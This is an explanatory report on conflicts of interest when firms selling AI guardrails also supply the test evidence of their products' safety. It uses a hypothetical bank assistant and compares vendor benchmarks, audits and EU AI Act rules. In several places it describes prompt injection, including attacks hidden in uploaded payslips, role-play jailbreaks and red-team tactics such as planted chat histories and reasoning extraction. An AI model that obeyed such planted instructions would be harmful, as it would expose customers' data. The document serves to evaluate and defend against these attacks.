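# Conflicts of interest when firms selling AI defenses also supply the evidence of safety

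## Who sells, who tests and who relies on the result

AI defenses are products and services that companies sell to protect AI systems from attack or misuse. They include software filters around a chatbot and teams that attack the chatbot on request to find its weak points. Buyers can rarely judge a defense by looking at it, so they rely on test results, and the company that sells the defense often designs, runs or pays for the test. The buyer may then show the same results to an auditor or regulator as compliance evidence, which is a document or figure offered to show that someone meets a legal, contractual or certification requirement. This creates a conflict of interest, because people who need to know whether an AI system is safe depend on a company that earns more when the tests indicate that it is.

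### A bank buys a guardrail

Suppose a bank puts an AI assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. The assistant runs on a large language model, a kind of AI that produces text, and it can look up account details. A fraudster might paste in a message telling it to ignore the bank's rules and reveal another customer's data. This is called prompt injection, which means planting text in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions. So the bank buys a guardrail, which is software that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and blocks what it classifies as harmful.

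The seller makes the guardrail and wants to sell it. The tester, who may be the seller's own staff, an outside laboratory or the bank, measures how well it works. The bank decides whether to buy it and offers the assistant to customers. The bank's auditor checks the bank's controls and will probably read the test report without repeating the test. The regulator supervises the bank and is even further removed from the testing.

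Real banks have similar arrangements. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the British bank NatWest that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and sends each case to the right team. AWS Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, supplies the basic filter against harmful and manipulative content. NatWest added its own controls, for instance against messages in languages other than English and questions about its internal processes, and ran the tests itself. The developers of another banking assistant, Ryt AI, screen customers' messages with an in-house model instead of relying on an outside seller (*Banking Done Right*, 2025).

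### What the tests measure

A guardrail's detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks in a test that it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Neither means much alone, because a guardrail that blocked every message would have a 100% detection rate and a 100% false positive rate.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including both dedicated guardrails and general-purpose models used for the same job. None of the three researchers sells guardrails. In their prompt-injection tests, Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. At those rates, Lakera Guard would catch 35 more attacks in every 1,000 than PIGuard. It would also block 141 more of every 1,000 harmless messages from the bank's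 customers, if they wrote like the harmless examples in the test, which they may not. An advertisement that gave only the detection rate would be truthful but would favor Lakera Guard.

Accuracy is a looser measure. It usually means the share of all test inputs, both attacks and harmless ones, that the system sorts correctly, so it depends on the mix of the two. If one input in ten is an attack, a guardrail that catches only 80% of attacks and never raises a false alarm is 98% accurate (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98). Atreya and colleagues report that NatWest's input guardrails detected prompt injection and hate speech with "over 98% accuracy". They give no false positive rate, so outside readers cannot tell how many attacks got through or how many honest customers the system turned away.

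The other common kind of test is red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system as an adversary would. At NatWest, the testers planted invented chat histories, manipulated code and tried to extract the assistant's internal reasoning. The bank then repaired the weaknesses and replayed the same attacks to check them. Such testing provides good evidence about the weaknesses the testers found but weak evidence about attacks nobody tried. If a red team reports no successful attack, the system may be strong or the team may have stopped early. According to *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, the work often happens "in collaboration with developers of AI". This gives the testers better access but also gives the developer a say in what they attack.

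### A conflict of interest is a situation

A bank can doubt a seller's test report without supposing that anyone lied. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which concerns medicine, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a judgment others rely on could be distorted by another interest of the person making it. For a guardrail, the judgment is an honest account of how well the product works. The other interest is usually money, which the *Principles* treats as legitimate within limits. The conflict exists whether or not the money changes anything, so finding one is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional".

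People told they have a conflict of interest often reply that others should look at their record or at the result. The committee rejected both replies. Outsiders can seldom establish motives. Many of the people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The second reply has somewhat more force for software than for medicine, since outsiders such as Waibl and colleagues can run their own tests. Such a test helps the bank only if it is run on the version the bank bought, with attacks like those the bank will face.

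Auditors and certifiers have sorted the ways in which a second interest does its work. The accountants' ethics board, IESBA (2025), lists five "threats", and IAS (2021), a body that accredits certifiers, names four of the same five in its training slides. In the bank's case the four might look like this:

- Self-interest: a laboratory earns a third of its income from the guardrail's seller and hopes for next year's order.
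- Self-review, which is assessing work that one designed, supplied or advised on oneself: a consultant sets up the bank's guardrail in March and tests it in June.
- Familiarity: a tester who has worked with the seller's engineers for years accepts their explanation of a missed attack without running it again.
- Pressure from the client, which both bodies call intimidation: the seller lets the laboratory know that it will go elsewhere unless the worst category of results leaves the report.

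The fifth item on IESBA's list is advocacy, which means promoting a client's position until one's objectivity suffers. A seller's own staff do this openly, and buyers presumably take it into account. The items on the list also overlap. Accredia (2016), the Italian accreditation body, associates both self-interest and self-review with certifiers that also offer consulting on the systems they certify.

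### Impartial, independent, certified, accredited

Impartiality means reaching a result without bias, whatever ties the assessor has. Independence means having no ties, such as ownership, fees or employment, that could bias the assessor. An engineer employed by the seller can measure a detection rate fairly, and a laboratory with no link to the seller can still favor a famous brand. The bank cannot observe impartiality directly, but it can read a contract or a list of shareholders, so rules about independence are easier to write. IESBA uses "independence" for both concepts. It requires "independence of mind" and "independence in appearance", which fails when a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the facts had compromised the assessor.

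ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines independence more narrowly, as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organization. A fee is not obviously a form of control, so a laboratory that depended on one seller's orders for its income might well count as independent under this definition.

Testing produces a measurement. For example, a laboratory runs 1,000 attacks by a set procedure, and the guardrail catches 930. Certification addresses whether 93% is enough. A third party formally states that a product, system or organization meets stated requirements, such as a standard that demands 90%. If the seller makes that statement about its own guardrail, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. In accreditation, a separate body formally recognizes the laboratory or certifier as competent and impartial, without examining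 any guardrail. European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, requires its members to be non-profit and free of conflicts of interest with the bodies they assess.

A seller can therefore hold a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, and the word "accredited" on a report applies to the laboratory rather than the product. The AI field uses these terms even more loosely. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper on the AI assurance trade, uses "certification" to mean the recognition of people's professional competence.

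### What "third party" leaves open

In the usual scheme, the first party supplies the thing being assessed, the second party is the customer, and a third party is neither. The labels depend on what is being tested, so the bank is a second party when it tests the guardrail it bought but the first party when it tests its own assistant with the guardrail inside. Atreya and colleagues all work for the bank's research group, so their finding that their results confirm the assistant's "suitability for deployment in regulated environments" is a first-party statement.

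A commissioned test is one that the maker of the product orders and pays for. The guardrail's seller picks a laboratory, pays it and tells it which attacks to run and which product settings to use. Nobody at the laboratory works for the seller. Whether this counts as third-party testing depends on the definition. The least demanding definition is in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method for assessing AI systems from outside.

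| Source | What makes an assessor a third party | The laboratory that the seller hires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC | Independent of the provider, with no interest as a user | Third party, unless the seller controls it |
| Groves and colleagues | No contract with the organization under assessment | Second party |
| Kim and colleagues | Outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system | Third party |

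Read literally, the definition by Kim and colleagues would include a coworker from another department, though they plainly want something stronger than internal review. Under a note in the ISO/IEC text, by contrast, an outside body that acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first party. A close enough briefing might amount to control, but the note sets no threshold. Groves and colleagues concede that the line between second and third party is blurred in practice, and that people call both kinds of work an "independent audit".

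The ambiguity matters more as governments and companies turn to outside assessment. Proposals in 2026 included audits of particular uses of AI, a single testing body, and government approval before release. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

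### Five questions to ask of a test

Five questions get further than the label does.

1. Who writes the test? Even testers with nothing to sell shape the score. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a forbidden request, for example as role play, so that the model complies. On jailbreaks Waibl and colleagues measured Lakera Guard at 95.3% detection and 81.9% false positives. They had counted an innocent question in a jailbreak's disguise as harmless, because they wanted to measure harmful intent. A seller could write the same test, count the disguise itself as the attack, and turn many of those errors into catches. Accidents matter too. In their first run a small model from the company Mistral scored about 97%, far ahead of the rest, on a test whose synthetic examples came from another Mistral model. After the researchers had those examples paraphrased, its score fell to 94%, and no other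 system's score moved materially.

2. Who chooses the tester? A seller with ten laboratories to pick from will tend to pick one whose methods suit its product, and the laboratories know this. Nobody has to lean on anyone. Giving the choice to the bank helps, but perhaps less than it seems to, because a bank that has already announced its assistant also wants a pass.

3. Who pays? IAS teaches certifiers that "a client paying for certification is a threat to impartiality", and most certifiers live on such payments. Somebody has to cover the cost, so the useful detail is whether the payer gains from a good score. A grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work of Waibl and colleagues.

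4. Who can keep a bad result private? Suppose a guardrail truly catches 90% of attacks, and each test uses 200 of them. Chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about two points. If the seller orders five such tests and publishes the best, the published figure will average a little over 92%, though every laboratory did honest work. With a smaller test or more attempts the gap widens.

5. Who bears the loss if the result is wrong? If the guardrail misses an attack and the assistant reveals account data, the first losses fall on customers and the bank. The seller loses some reputation and whatever its contract obliges it to pay. The laboratory may lose nothing. A certificate does not change this by itself, since under the ISO/IEC definitions a statement of conformity carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own.

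In the simplest kind of commissioned test, the seller approves the attacks, chooses and pays the laboratory, and decides whether anyone else sees the report, while the bank and its customers bear most of the loss if a figure is wrong. The laboratory still qualifies as a third party under two of the three definitions in the table.

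## How a seller's test result becomes compliance evidence

A seller's test result passes through several documents before it reaches the regulator, and most of the people who write them have read only the previous one. Suppose the bank now wants its assistant to handle loan applications by reading the payslips customers upload and scoring each applicant. The figures below are illustrative, but the steps are typical.

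### One detection rate and five readers

The seller's report is decent. It covers version 3.1 of the guardrail at its strictest setting. The testers ran 1,000 attacks and the guardrail caught 930, so the cover shows a detection rate of 93%. A table inside shows that the guardrail caught 784 of the 800 attacks that testers typed straight into the chat (98%), but only 146 of the 200 that they hid in documents (73%). The guardrail also flagged 6% of harmless messages.

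The bank's purchasing team sends every software supplier the same security questionnaire, which includes a question about whether the supplier tests for prompt injection and what evidence it can attach. The seller answers "yes, 93%" and attaches the report. Someone at the bank checks that the seller answered yes and attached a readable file. The two kinds of attack and the false positive rate appear only in the attached report.

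Buyers in healthcare and other critical services also still judge suppliers largely by documents, self-attestations and point-in-time audits, according to *Framework Implementation Maturity in Blockchain-Based Third-Party Compliance Assessment* (2026). Some of these documents are careful. In *Attestation of Security* (2025), the security firm XMCO names the exact version of the Dassault Systèmes platform it assessed (not an AI product), the date and the methods. It requires annual reassessment and notice of any code changes, and states that the certificate offers no guarantee. These details are lost when a questionnaire records the certificate as a ticked box.

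Next, an analyst updates the bank's risk file, which lists what could go wrong and what the bank does about it. The new entry reads "prompt injection: guardrail, 93% effective, remaining risk low". The form has no column for the product's version or setting. Two months later, customers complain about blocked messages, so the bank's engineers choose a looser setting. Meanwhile, the seller ships version 3.4, and nobody edits the entry to reflect either change.

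The auditor samples 25 of the bank's 400 controls, including the guardrail. For each control, the auditor checks that evidence exists, that it is less than a year old and that a manager approved it. The guardrail passes. Checklists encourage this kind of audit. *Article 15*, a guide to the EU rule on accuracy and security from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no item on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". The answer is yes whether the guardrail caught 93% of attacks or 40%. Outside reviews of AI developers can have the same limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic commits to roughly annual third-party reviews but restricts them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

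Finally, the regulator asks how the bank protects loan applicants. The bank sends the risk file, the auditor's letter and the seller's report. All three documents rest on one test, so their agreement doesn't corroborate its result. The more relevant figure was 73%, because a fraudster would probably hide an attack in a payslip. At that rate, 270 of every 1,000 attacks get through, compared with the 70 that the risk file implies. Even the 73% comes from a version and a setting that the bank no longer uses.

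Nobody lied at any point, and a reader who opened the attachment could have recovered most of what went missing.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from whom

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, applies its main testing duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring as an example, but not general customer assistants, so these duties probably didn't cover the bank's original assistant but will cover the loan version. They fall mainly on the "provider", who develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The bank is the provider here, even though it bought the guardrail.

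The rule on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their behavior, including with inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits that description, although the article does not use the term. The article sets no minimum score and does not require an outside tester.

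Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, but they are late. By October 2026 the EU had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. The European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the others. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, expect the coming standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers, including which metrics to use, how to weigh them against each other, what data to test on and what score is good enough.

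The Act is much more specific about paperwork. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must compile a technical file from which authorities can assess compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents. The bank's risk entry would supply very little of it:

| Required in the technical file | Seller's report | Bank's risk entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of relevant software | 3.1 | Missing |
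| Test data and their main characteristics | 800 typed attacks, 200 hidden ones, some harmless messages | Missing |
| Metrics, and why they suit this system | Two metrics, no reasons | One metric, no reasons |
| Test logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | Signed report, no logs | Missing |
| How the provider integrated outside tools | Outside the seller's knowledge | "Guardrail" |

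The file also has to cover the whole assistant. A flawless report on the guardrail would still leave the bank with tests to run.

The bank will have some help getting the missing details. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires a provider and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A breach can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt.

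Who checks the file depends on the type of system. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, including the one that covers credit scoring, the Act prescribes an internal procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. A notified body is an outside assessor designated by national authorities and subject to the independence conditions in Article 31. Under the internal procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical file. A bank that is the provider of its credit-scoring system therefore assesses its own compliance.

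In the remaining area, biometrics, providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply official standards or specifications. Most of these do not exist yet, so for now providers would need a notified body. For AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices, those laws determine whether an outside body takes part in the assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

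The 2026 amendment also delayed the high-risk rules. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to missing standards and member states' slowness in setting up authorities. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that launched its loan assistant in November 2027 and then left its design unchanged could avoid the technical file for years. A system that has been assessed needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but whether a new guardrail version counts as one will probably be disputed.

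### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 accept

Outside the EU's rules, buyers often ask for two other documents. One is a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organizations manage AI. The standard requires an organization to assess its AI risks, define how it will test its systems, oversee its suppliers and keep records. A certifier interviews staff and samples the records to check whether the organization follows its own process. The organization chooses the metrics and pass marks. A seller's test report, filed under the right supplier procedure, could well serve as a record, but the certificate would cover only the management system and would not confirm the report's 93% figure.

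Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports under rules written by the AICPA, the US accountants' body. The company being examined describes its own system and asserts that its controls meet set criteria. These criteria always cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, by sampling tickets, logs and approvals.

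A SOC 2 report on the guardrail's seller can show that a second engineer reviews each code change and that former employees lose their access. It normally doesn't cover how many attacks the guardrail catches. Companies may also append information that the accountant's opinion does not cover. If the seller put a detection rate there, a hurried reader could easily trust it as if the accountant had checked it, because it would be in the same file as a clean opinion from an independent firm. Newer schemes such as AIUC-1, a private standard tied to insurance, are meant to cover the AI's behavior as well.

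### How vendors sell the paperwork

Companies that test or defend AI systems have noticed that buyers need compliance documents. SecureIQLab, a Texas laboratory that tests security products, offers "audit-ready, versioned validation records". SecureIQLab (2026) stated in a press release of 24 March that organizations must be able to show by 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act's deadline, that their high-risk systems "have been independently evaluated".

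The date in the press release was correct for Annex III when the release came out, although a proposal to postpone it was already under discussion. The stated requirement was wrong then and is still wrong for most of Annex III. A bank that scores loan applicants must follow the internal procedure, and so must a company that supplies employers with software for ranking job applications. Where the Act requires an outside assessment, only a designated body can perform it, so a laboratory's report could support that assessment but not replace it. SecureIQLab's *Independent validation. The layer your stack is missing* uses softer wording, saying that organizations "need independent validation to verify compliance claims", which is defensible as advice. However, a buyer who believed the press release might pay for a report that the law does not require and then assume they had complied with the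 law.

SecureIQLab funds its own tests and includes harmless traffic in them, so its records could restore some of the information missing from the bank's risk file.

Gray Swan, which sells attack testing, goes further by promising "methodology documentation that satisfies regulators and auditors" in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, though it does not name the regulators. There is no official threshold yet under Article 15 for such documentation to meet, and the bank would still have to explain why the tests suit its own assistant. But Gray Swan also offers transcripts and raw data from its attacks, which are much closer to the logs in the technical file than a percentage is.

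Other sellers are more careful about the law. Synack, another attack-testing company, gives the new dates correctly in *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*. It describes the Act's security requirements as going beyond governance paperwork and adds that "security teams are increasingly turning to AI pentesting to close that gap". The security firm Raptoric also reported the move to December 2027 in a press release, which appeared in the National Law Review as *Raptoric Launches Security Testing for High-Risk AI Systems*. Raptoric argued that Article 15 calls for testing with attacks such as prompt injection. That seems a fair reading, since a provider can hardly show that a system resists attack without attacking it, but the provider's own staff may do the testing.

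Because of this marketing, sellers also compete on how readily an auditor will accept the report. Clear dates and methods help the auditor and inform the bank. A prominent table of the attacks that got through would also inform the bank, but it would make the report harder to sell.

### Where the chain can fail

The auditor inherits the seller's test design. If the bank's auditor had rerun the same 1,000 attacks on the same version and got exactly 93%, the loan assistant would be no safer, because the weakness is in the test's mix of attacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors "define evaluation metrics and criteria rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". The proposal is aimed at the leading AI developers, who can afford long audits. An auditor with 25 controls to check in two weeks will rarely have the time or the mandate to design a new test.

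Many buyers can also share one error. If fifty banks rely on the same report, all fifty are vulnerable to attacks hidden in payslips, even though each bank's file looks fine by itself. A fraudster who finds the weakness at one bank can then try it at the others. Hiring a separate auditor may not help if that auditor depends on similar technology. For this reason, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits of AI agents partly by which models, guardrails and tools the auditor shares with the audited system. Pairs that share all of them get the lowest grade, and pairs that share no component trained on data get the highest. The Mistral model's inflated first score in the comparison by Waibl and colleagues shows that the concern is realistic.

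A metric chosen to sell a product can end up being used to judge its safety. The seller put 93% on the cover because it was a single high number. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, says that once such a score enters the instructions for use, "deployers configure around it". The newsletter treats this mainly as useful discipline, since authorities can then test a system against its provider's own declaration. That works if the metric was a good one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a skin cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population. In the bank's case, the seller can raise the score by adding easy typed attacks to the test, and every later document would record an improvement.

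The least clear part is who can vouch for the claim that the loan assistant resists prompt injection. The bank, as provider, is legally responsible for the assistant. The seller tested an older version of the guardrail and never saw the assistant. The purchasing team collected a report, the analyst copied a number from it, and the auditor confirmed that the number had a document behind it. Each can defend their own step, but none can vouch for the claim. The signatures that Annex IV requires help somewhat, but a person who signs a test report vouches for the test, not for its relevance to payslips. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* requires a named human to issue the audit opinion, with the authority to withhold it. A bank could apply the same rule to its risk file.

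### What buyers can check for themselves

The usual defense of this arrangement is that buyers cannot do better. A large bank may employ a few people who can write good attacks, and a small lender probably employs none. The seller sees attacks against all its customers and knows the product's internals, while a bank may see only an online service whose version changes without notice. If fifty banks each built their own tests, they would pay fifty times for similar work, and most would do it worse than the seller.

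This is a good argument against expecting every buyer to run its own tests, but a weaker one for trusting the seller. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that few people can crash-test a car, so they rely on independent tests. The memo overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, since researchers such as Waibl and colleagues do test products in which they have no stake. The claim is probably closer to the truth for the evidence in a bank's risk file.

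Much of the information lost in the bank's chain could also have been kept without special skill. An analyst can copy the version, setting, attack mix and false positive rate into the risk file in a few minutes, and an engineer who changes the setting can tell the analyst.

Even a crude test would have exposed the main error. Suppose the bank hid 100 known attacks in sample payslips and ran them through its own assistant. If the guardrail's true detection rate on such attacks were 93%, about 7 would get through, give or take 3. At 73%, about 27 would, give or take 4, so the bank could easily tell the two results apart. A good result would prove less than a bad one, because a determined fraudster will write better attacks than the ones in public collections.

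Access should become easier once the written agreements with suppliers become compulsory, but testing skill will remain scarce. A small lender that wants more than a crude test will still depend on attacks that someone else, often the seller, chose.

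## Guardrail makers that publish their own benchmarks

A bank looking for a guardrail will soon find rankings, often published by a company that sells one of the ranked products. GuardionAI's *Runtime Guardrail & LLM Security Benchmark* ranks four guardrails by how well they detect prompt injection and similar attacks. GuardionAI's own product, ModernGuard, comes first with 86.3%, ahead of products from Microsoft's Azure (43.0%), Google Cloud (18.7%) and AWS (10.8%). The company calls its benchmarks "independent" and offers them for procurement and security reviews.

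Other guardrail makers have also tested AWS, with very different results from the earlier score, which looks alarming for a bank like NatWest because its assistant uses a filter from the same Amazon service. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) describes a test of more than 28,000 prompts by Alice, another seller. In July 2026, NeuralTrust tested its own jailbreak detector and two rivals on 21,600 prompts. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DKnownAI Guard, a product of their employer, Beijing Caizhi Tech.

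| Who ran the test | Attacks caught by own product | By AWS | By Azure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GuardionAI | 84.6% | 5.7% | 27.9% |
| Alice (Johnston) | 82.6% | 46.3% | 27.3% |
| NeuralTrust | 92.0% | 44.8% to 74.1%, depending on the setting | 33.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 96.5% | 87.2% | 83.9% |

The four tests used different attacks, languages and settings, so their results needn't agree. Still, the range from 6% to 87% for AWS suggests that a detection rate depends at least as much on the test as on the product. The consultancy Wavestone, which had no guardrail of its own in the comparison, got different results again. In its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, AWS, Azure and Google all scored above 80% on the measure that GuardionAI uses, and AWS was the best at blocking malicious prompts.

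Each of the four sellers also came first on the measure it put forward. In Alice's test, an open-source model from Deepset caught 95.5% of attacks, more than Alice did, but it flagged 77% of harmless inputs, so Alice led on the combined score.

Some of these wins may be deserved. A bioinformatics study gives a rough idea of how much authorship can matter. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* compares how the same new methods performed in the papers that introduced them and in later papers whose authors had no stake in either method being compared. The new method beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introductory papers, but in only 64.3% of comparisons in the neutral papers. The new methods were still better on average, but much less reliably than their inventors reported. The sample is small, and the inventors were competing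 for citations rather than customers.

### The arithmetic behind GuardionAI's ranking

GuardionAI ranks products by F1, which combines recall (the detection rate) with precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low.

Precision depends on what share of the inputs are attacks. GuardionAI doesn't give that share, but readers can calculate it from the company's full table. ModernGuard's precision is 88.1%, so it raised about 7.4 correct alerts for each false one (0.881 / 0.119). It caught 84.6% of attacks and flagged 16.3% of harmless inputs, so an attack was about 5.2 times as likely to trigger it as a harmless input. Attacks must therefore have outnumbered harmless inputs by about 1.4 to 1 (7.4 / 5.2), so about 59% of the inputs were attacks. The same calculation for the other three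 products gives 55% to 59%.

On a test like that, a program that flagged every input would have an F1 of 71% to 74%, enough for second place on the leaderboard and well ahead of Azure.

A bank's customers are mostly not attackers. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is an attack, which is an illustrative figure, and that the rates from GuardionAI's test carry over to the bank. In 100,000 messages there would be 100 attacks:

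| Guardrail | F1 on GuardionAI's test | Attacks caught (of 100) | False alarms | Alerts that are real | F1 at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernGuard | 86.3% | 85 | about 16,300 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Azure | 43.0% | 28 | about 2,400 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Google | 18.7% | 11 | about 4,700 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| AWS | 10.8% | 6 | about 300 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

AWS now comes first and ModernGuard third, although the measure and each product's two error rates are unchanged. AWS overtakes ModernGuard on F1 once fewer than about one message in 120 is an attack. AWS also comes first on GuardionAI's original mix if the products are ranked by precision, where it has the highest score (96.3%), or by false positive rate, where it has the lowest (0.3%).

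AWS is still not a good choice on these figures, since it would miss 94 of the 100 attacks. ModernGuard would catch 79 more, but it would also raise about 16,000 more false alarms, or roughly 200 for each extra attack caught. That could be worthwhile if a flagged customer only has to rephrase a question and a successful attack empties an account, but it is probably unworkable if an employee has to read every flagged message. The bank can't use F1 to decide whether the extra false alarms are acceptable, because F1 doesn't measure how much harm either kind of error does.

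GuardionAI could therefore have reached its ranking without reporting any false numbers. Regulators can pursue sellers over accuracy claims, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with the weapons-scanner maker Evolv, but an accurate figure from a favorable mix of tests is harder to fault than an invented one.

Sellers can disclose when a high benchmark score means little. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe tests of a detector from their company, Constellation Network, on 16 public benchmarks. They report that flagging every input would score 84.44% on this mix, so readers can see that an F1 of 85% would be barely better.

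The same arithmetic can also expose mistakes. GuardionAI's *ModernGuard-1*, which describes a new version released in January 2026, reports an F1 of 96.3% for that version. The competitors' F1 scores are identical to those on the leaderboard, so GuardionAI probably didn't test them again. However, the miss rate listed for AWS has dropped from 94.3% to 5.1%. On a test with roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, that miss rate and the stated false positive rate of 1.9% would give AWS an F1 of about 96%, but the same row lists 10.8%. The "English" and "Multilingual" columns contain the leaderboard's old precision and recall figures for these products, so someone may simply have mixed up the table, which didn't need approval from anyone outside the company before buyers could read it.

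### DKnownAI Guard's narrow win

The test by Li and colleagues is better documented. They drew 1,018 inputs at random from eight public datasets whose contents had all been labeled malicious. They reviewed each input and judged that 852 were real threats and 166 were not. They then sent all the inputs to DKnownAI Guard, AWS, Azure and Lakera Guard, and compared the results with their own labels.

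DKnownAI Guard caught 822 of the 852 attacks (96.5%), ahead of Lakera with 812 (95.3%), AWS with 743 and Azure with 715. It let through 150 of the 166 harmless inputs (90.4%), compared with 149 for AWS, 145 for Lakera and 142 for Azure. The paper's summary emphasizes that DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures.

The seller's product beat AWS by only one harmless input, so the two could have tied if the team had labeled one disputed input as an attack. Its lead over Lakera is ten attacks, which could easily be chance if the two products mostly missed different ones. All the authors work for the seller, and they don't report how many people labeled each input or how often those people disagreed. They say the labeling came before the products' answers, which is the right order because knowing the answers could bias close calls in favor of the seller's product.

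The harmless inputs were also unusual because they came from collections of attacks, so most look suspicious. A bank's real customers would probably trigger fewer false alarms. Li and colleagues attribute low scores on these inputs to the data "rather than a deficiency in the guardrails themselves", but in their conclusions they treat Azure's low score on the same inputs as a sign of "a common deficiency in current security guardrails".

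An appendix gives the setting for each competitor. The team counted Azure as blocking an input at any severity above zero, which helps it catch attacks but also causes more false alarms. It counted Lakera Guard's alerts only at high confidence. A looser setting might have closed the gap of ten attacks, but let through fewer harmless inputs. Either choice is defensible, and the disclosure lets readers see which way it shifts the results.

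### IBM on a benchmark that it didn't build

IBM also advertises a first place, but on *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), a benchmark it did not create. *GuardBench* uses 40 datasets to test whether guardrail models can tell safe text from unsafe text. Bassani and Sanchez both work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and neither had a product among the models they compared.

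Bassani and Sanchez made some choices that would have been less attractive to a seller. They marked scores where a model had trained on data from the same collection as the test. They also tested a general-purpose Mistral model with no special guardrail training. When they gave it the written policy of MD-Judge, a dedicated guardrail built on a Mistral model, it often beat MD-Judge. A company that sells a specialized model has little reason to check whether a well-instructed general one would be good enough, and Bassani and Sanchez point out that recent papers introducing guardrail models had left out such comparisons.

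IBM's Granite Guardian models came out after the paper and entered the online leaderboard in 2025. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, they took six of the top ten places. IBM's best four models scored 85% or 86%, while the best model from Nvidia or Meta, the only other companies in the top ten, scored 82%. On the page for the benchmark's software, Bassani invites model makers to submit their own results, so some of the scores may come from companies testing their own models. The scripts and IBM's models are public, so readers who doubt the scores can repeat the test.

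The separation kept IBM from controlling the benchmark's questions, but IBM still decided how to advertise it. IBM Research describes GuardBench as a measure of how well models detect jailbreaks and "hallucinated" (made-up) content. Bassani and Sanchez deliberately excluded jailbreak datasets, and they tested for harmful content, not made-up content. They also left out closed commercial products. GuardBench is therefore good evidence of how well IBM's models detect harmful content, but it doesn't help a bank choose between AWS, Azure and Lakera.

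### Other choices that move a score

A seller who runs its own comparison has several more decisions to make, and each can be worth tens of points.

The selection of attacks probably has the most influence on a benchmark's results. In NeuralTrust's test, Azure caught 70% of attempts to override the system's instructions but none of the indirect attacks. AWS caught 96% of the overrides and 40% of attacks written as fragmentary templates. An author could honestly report almost any figure between those extremes by changing the mix of attacks. NeuralTrust acknowledges that it built the test around its own categories, which it calls "a home-field advantage". *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* describes a subtler bias, in which researchers keep adjusting a new method to the datasets they use during development, perhaps without noticing.

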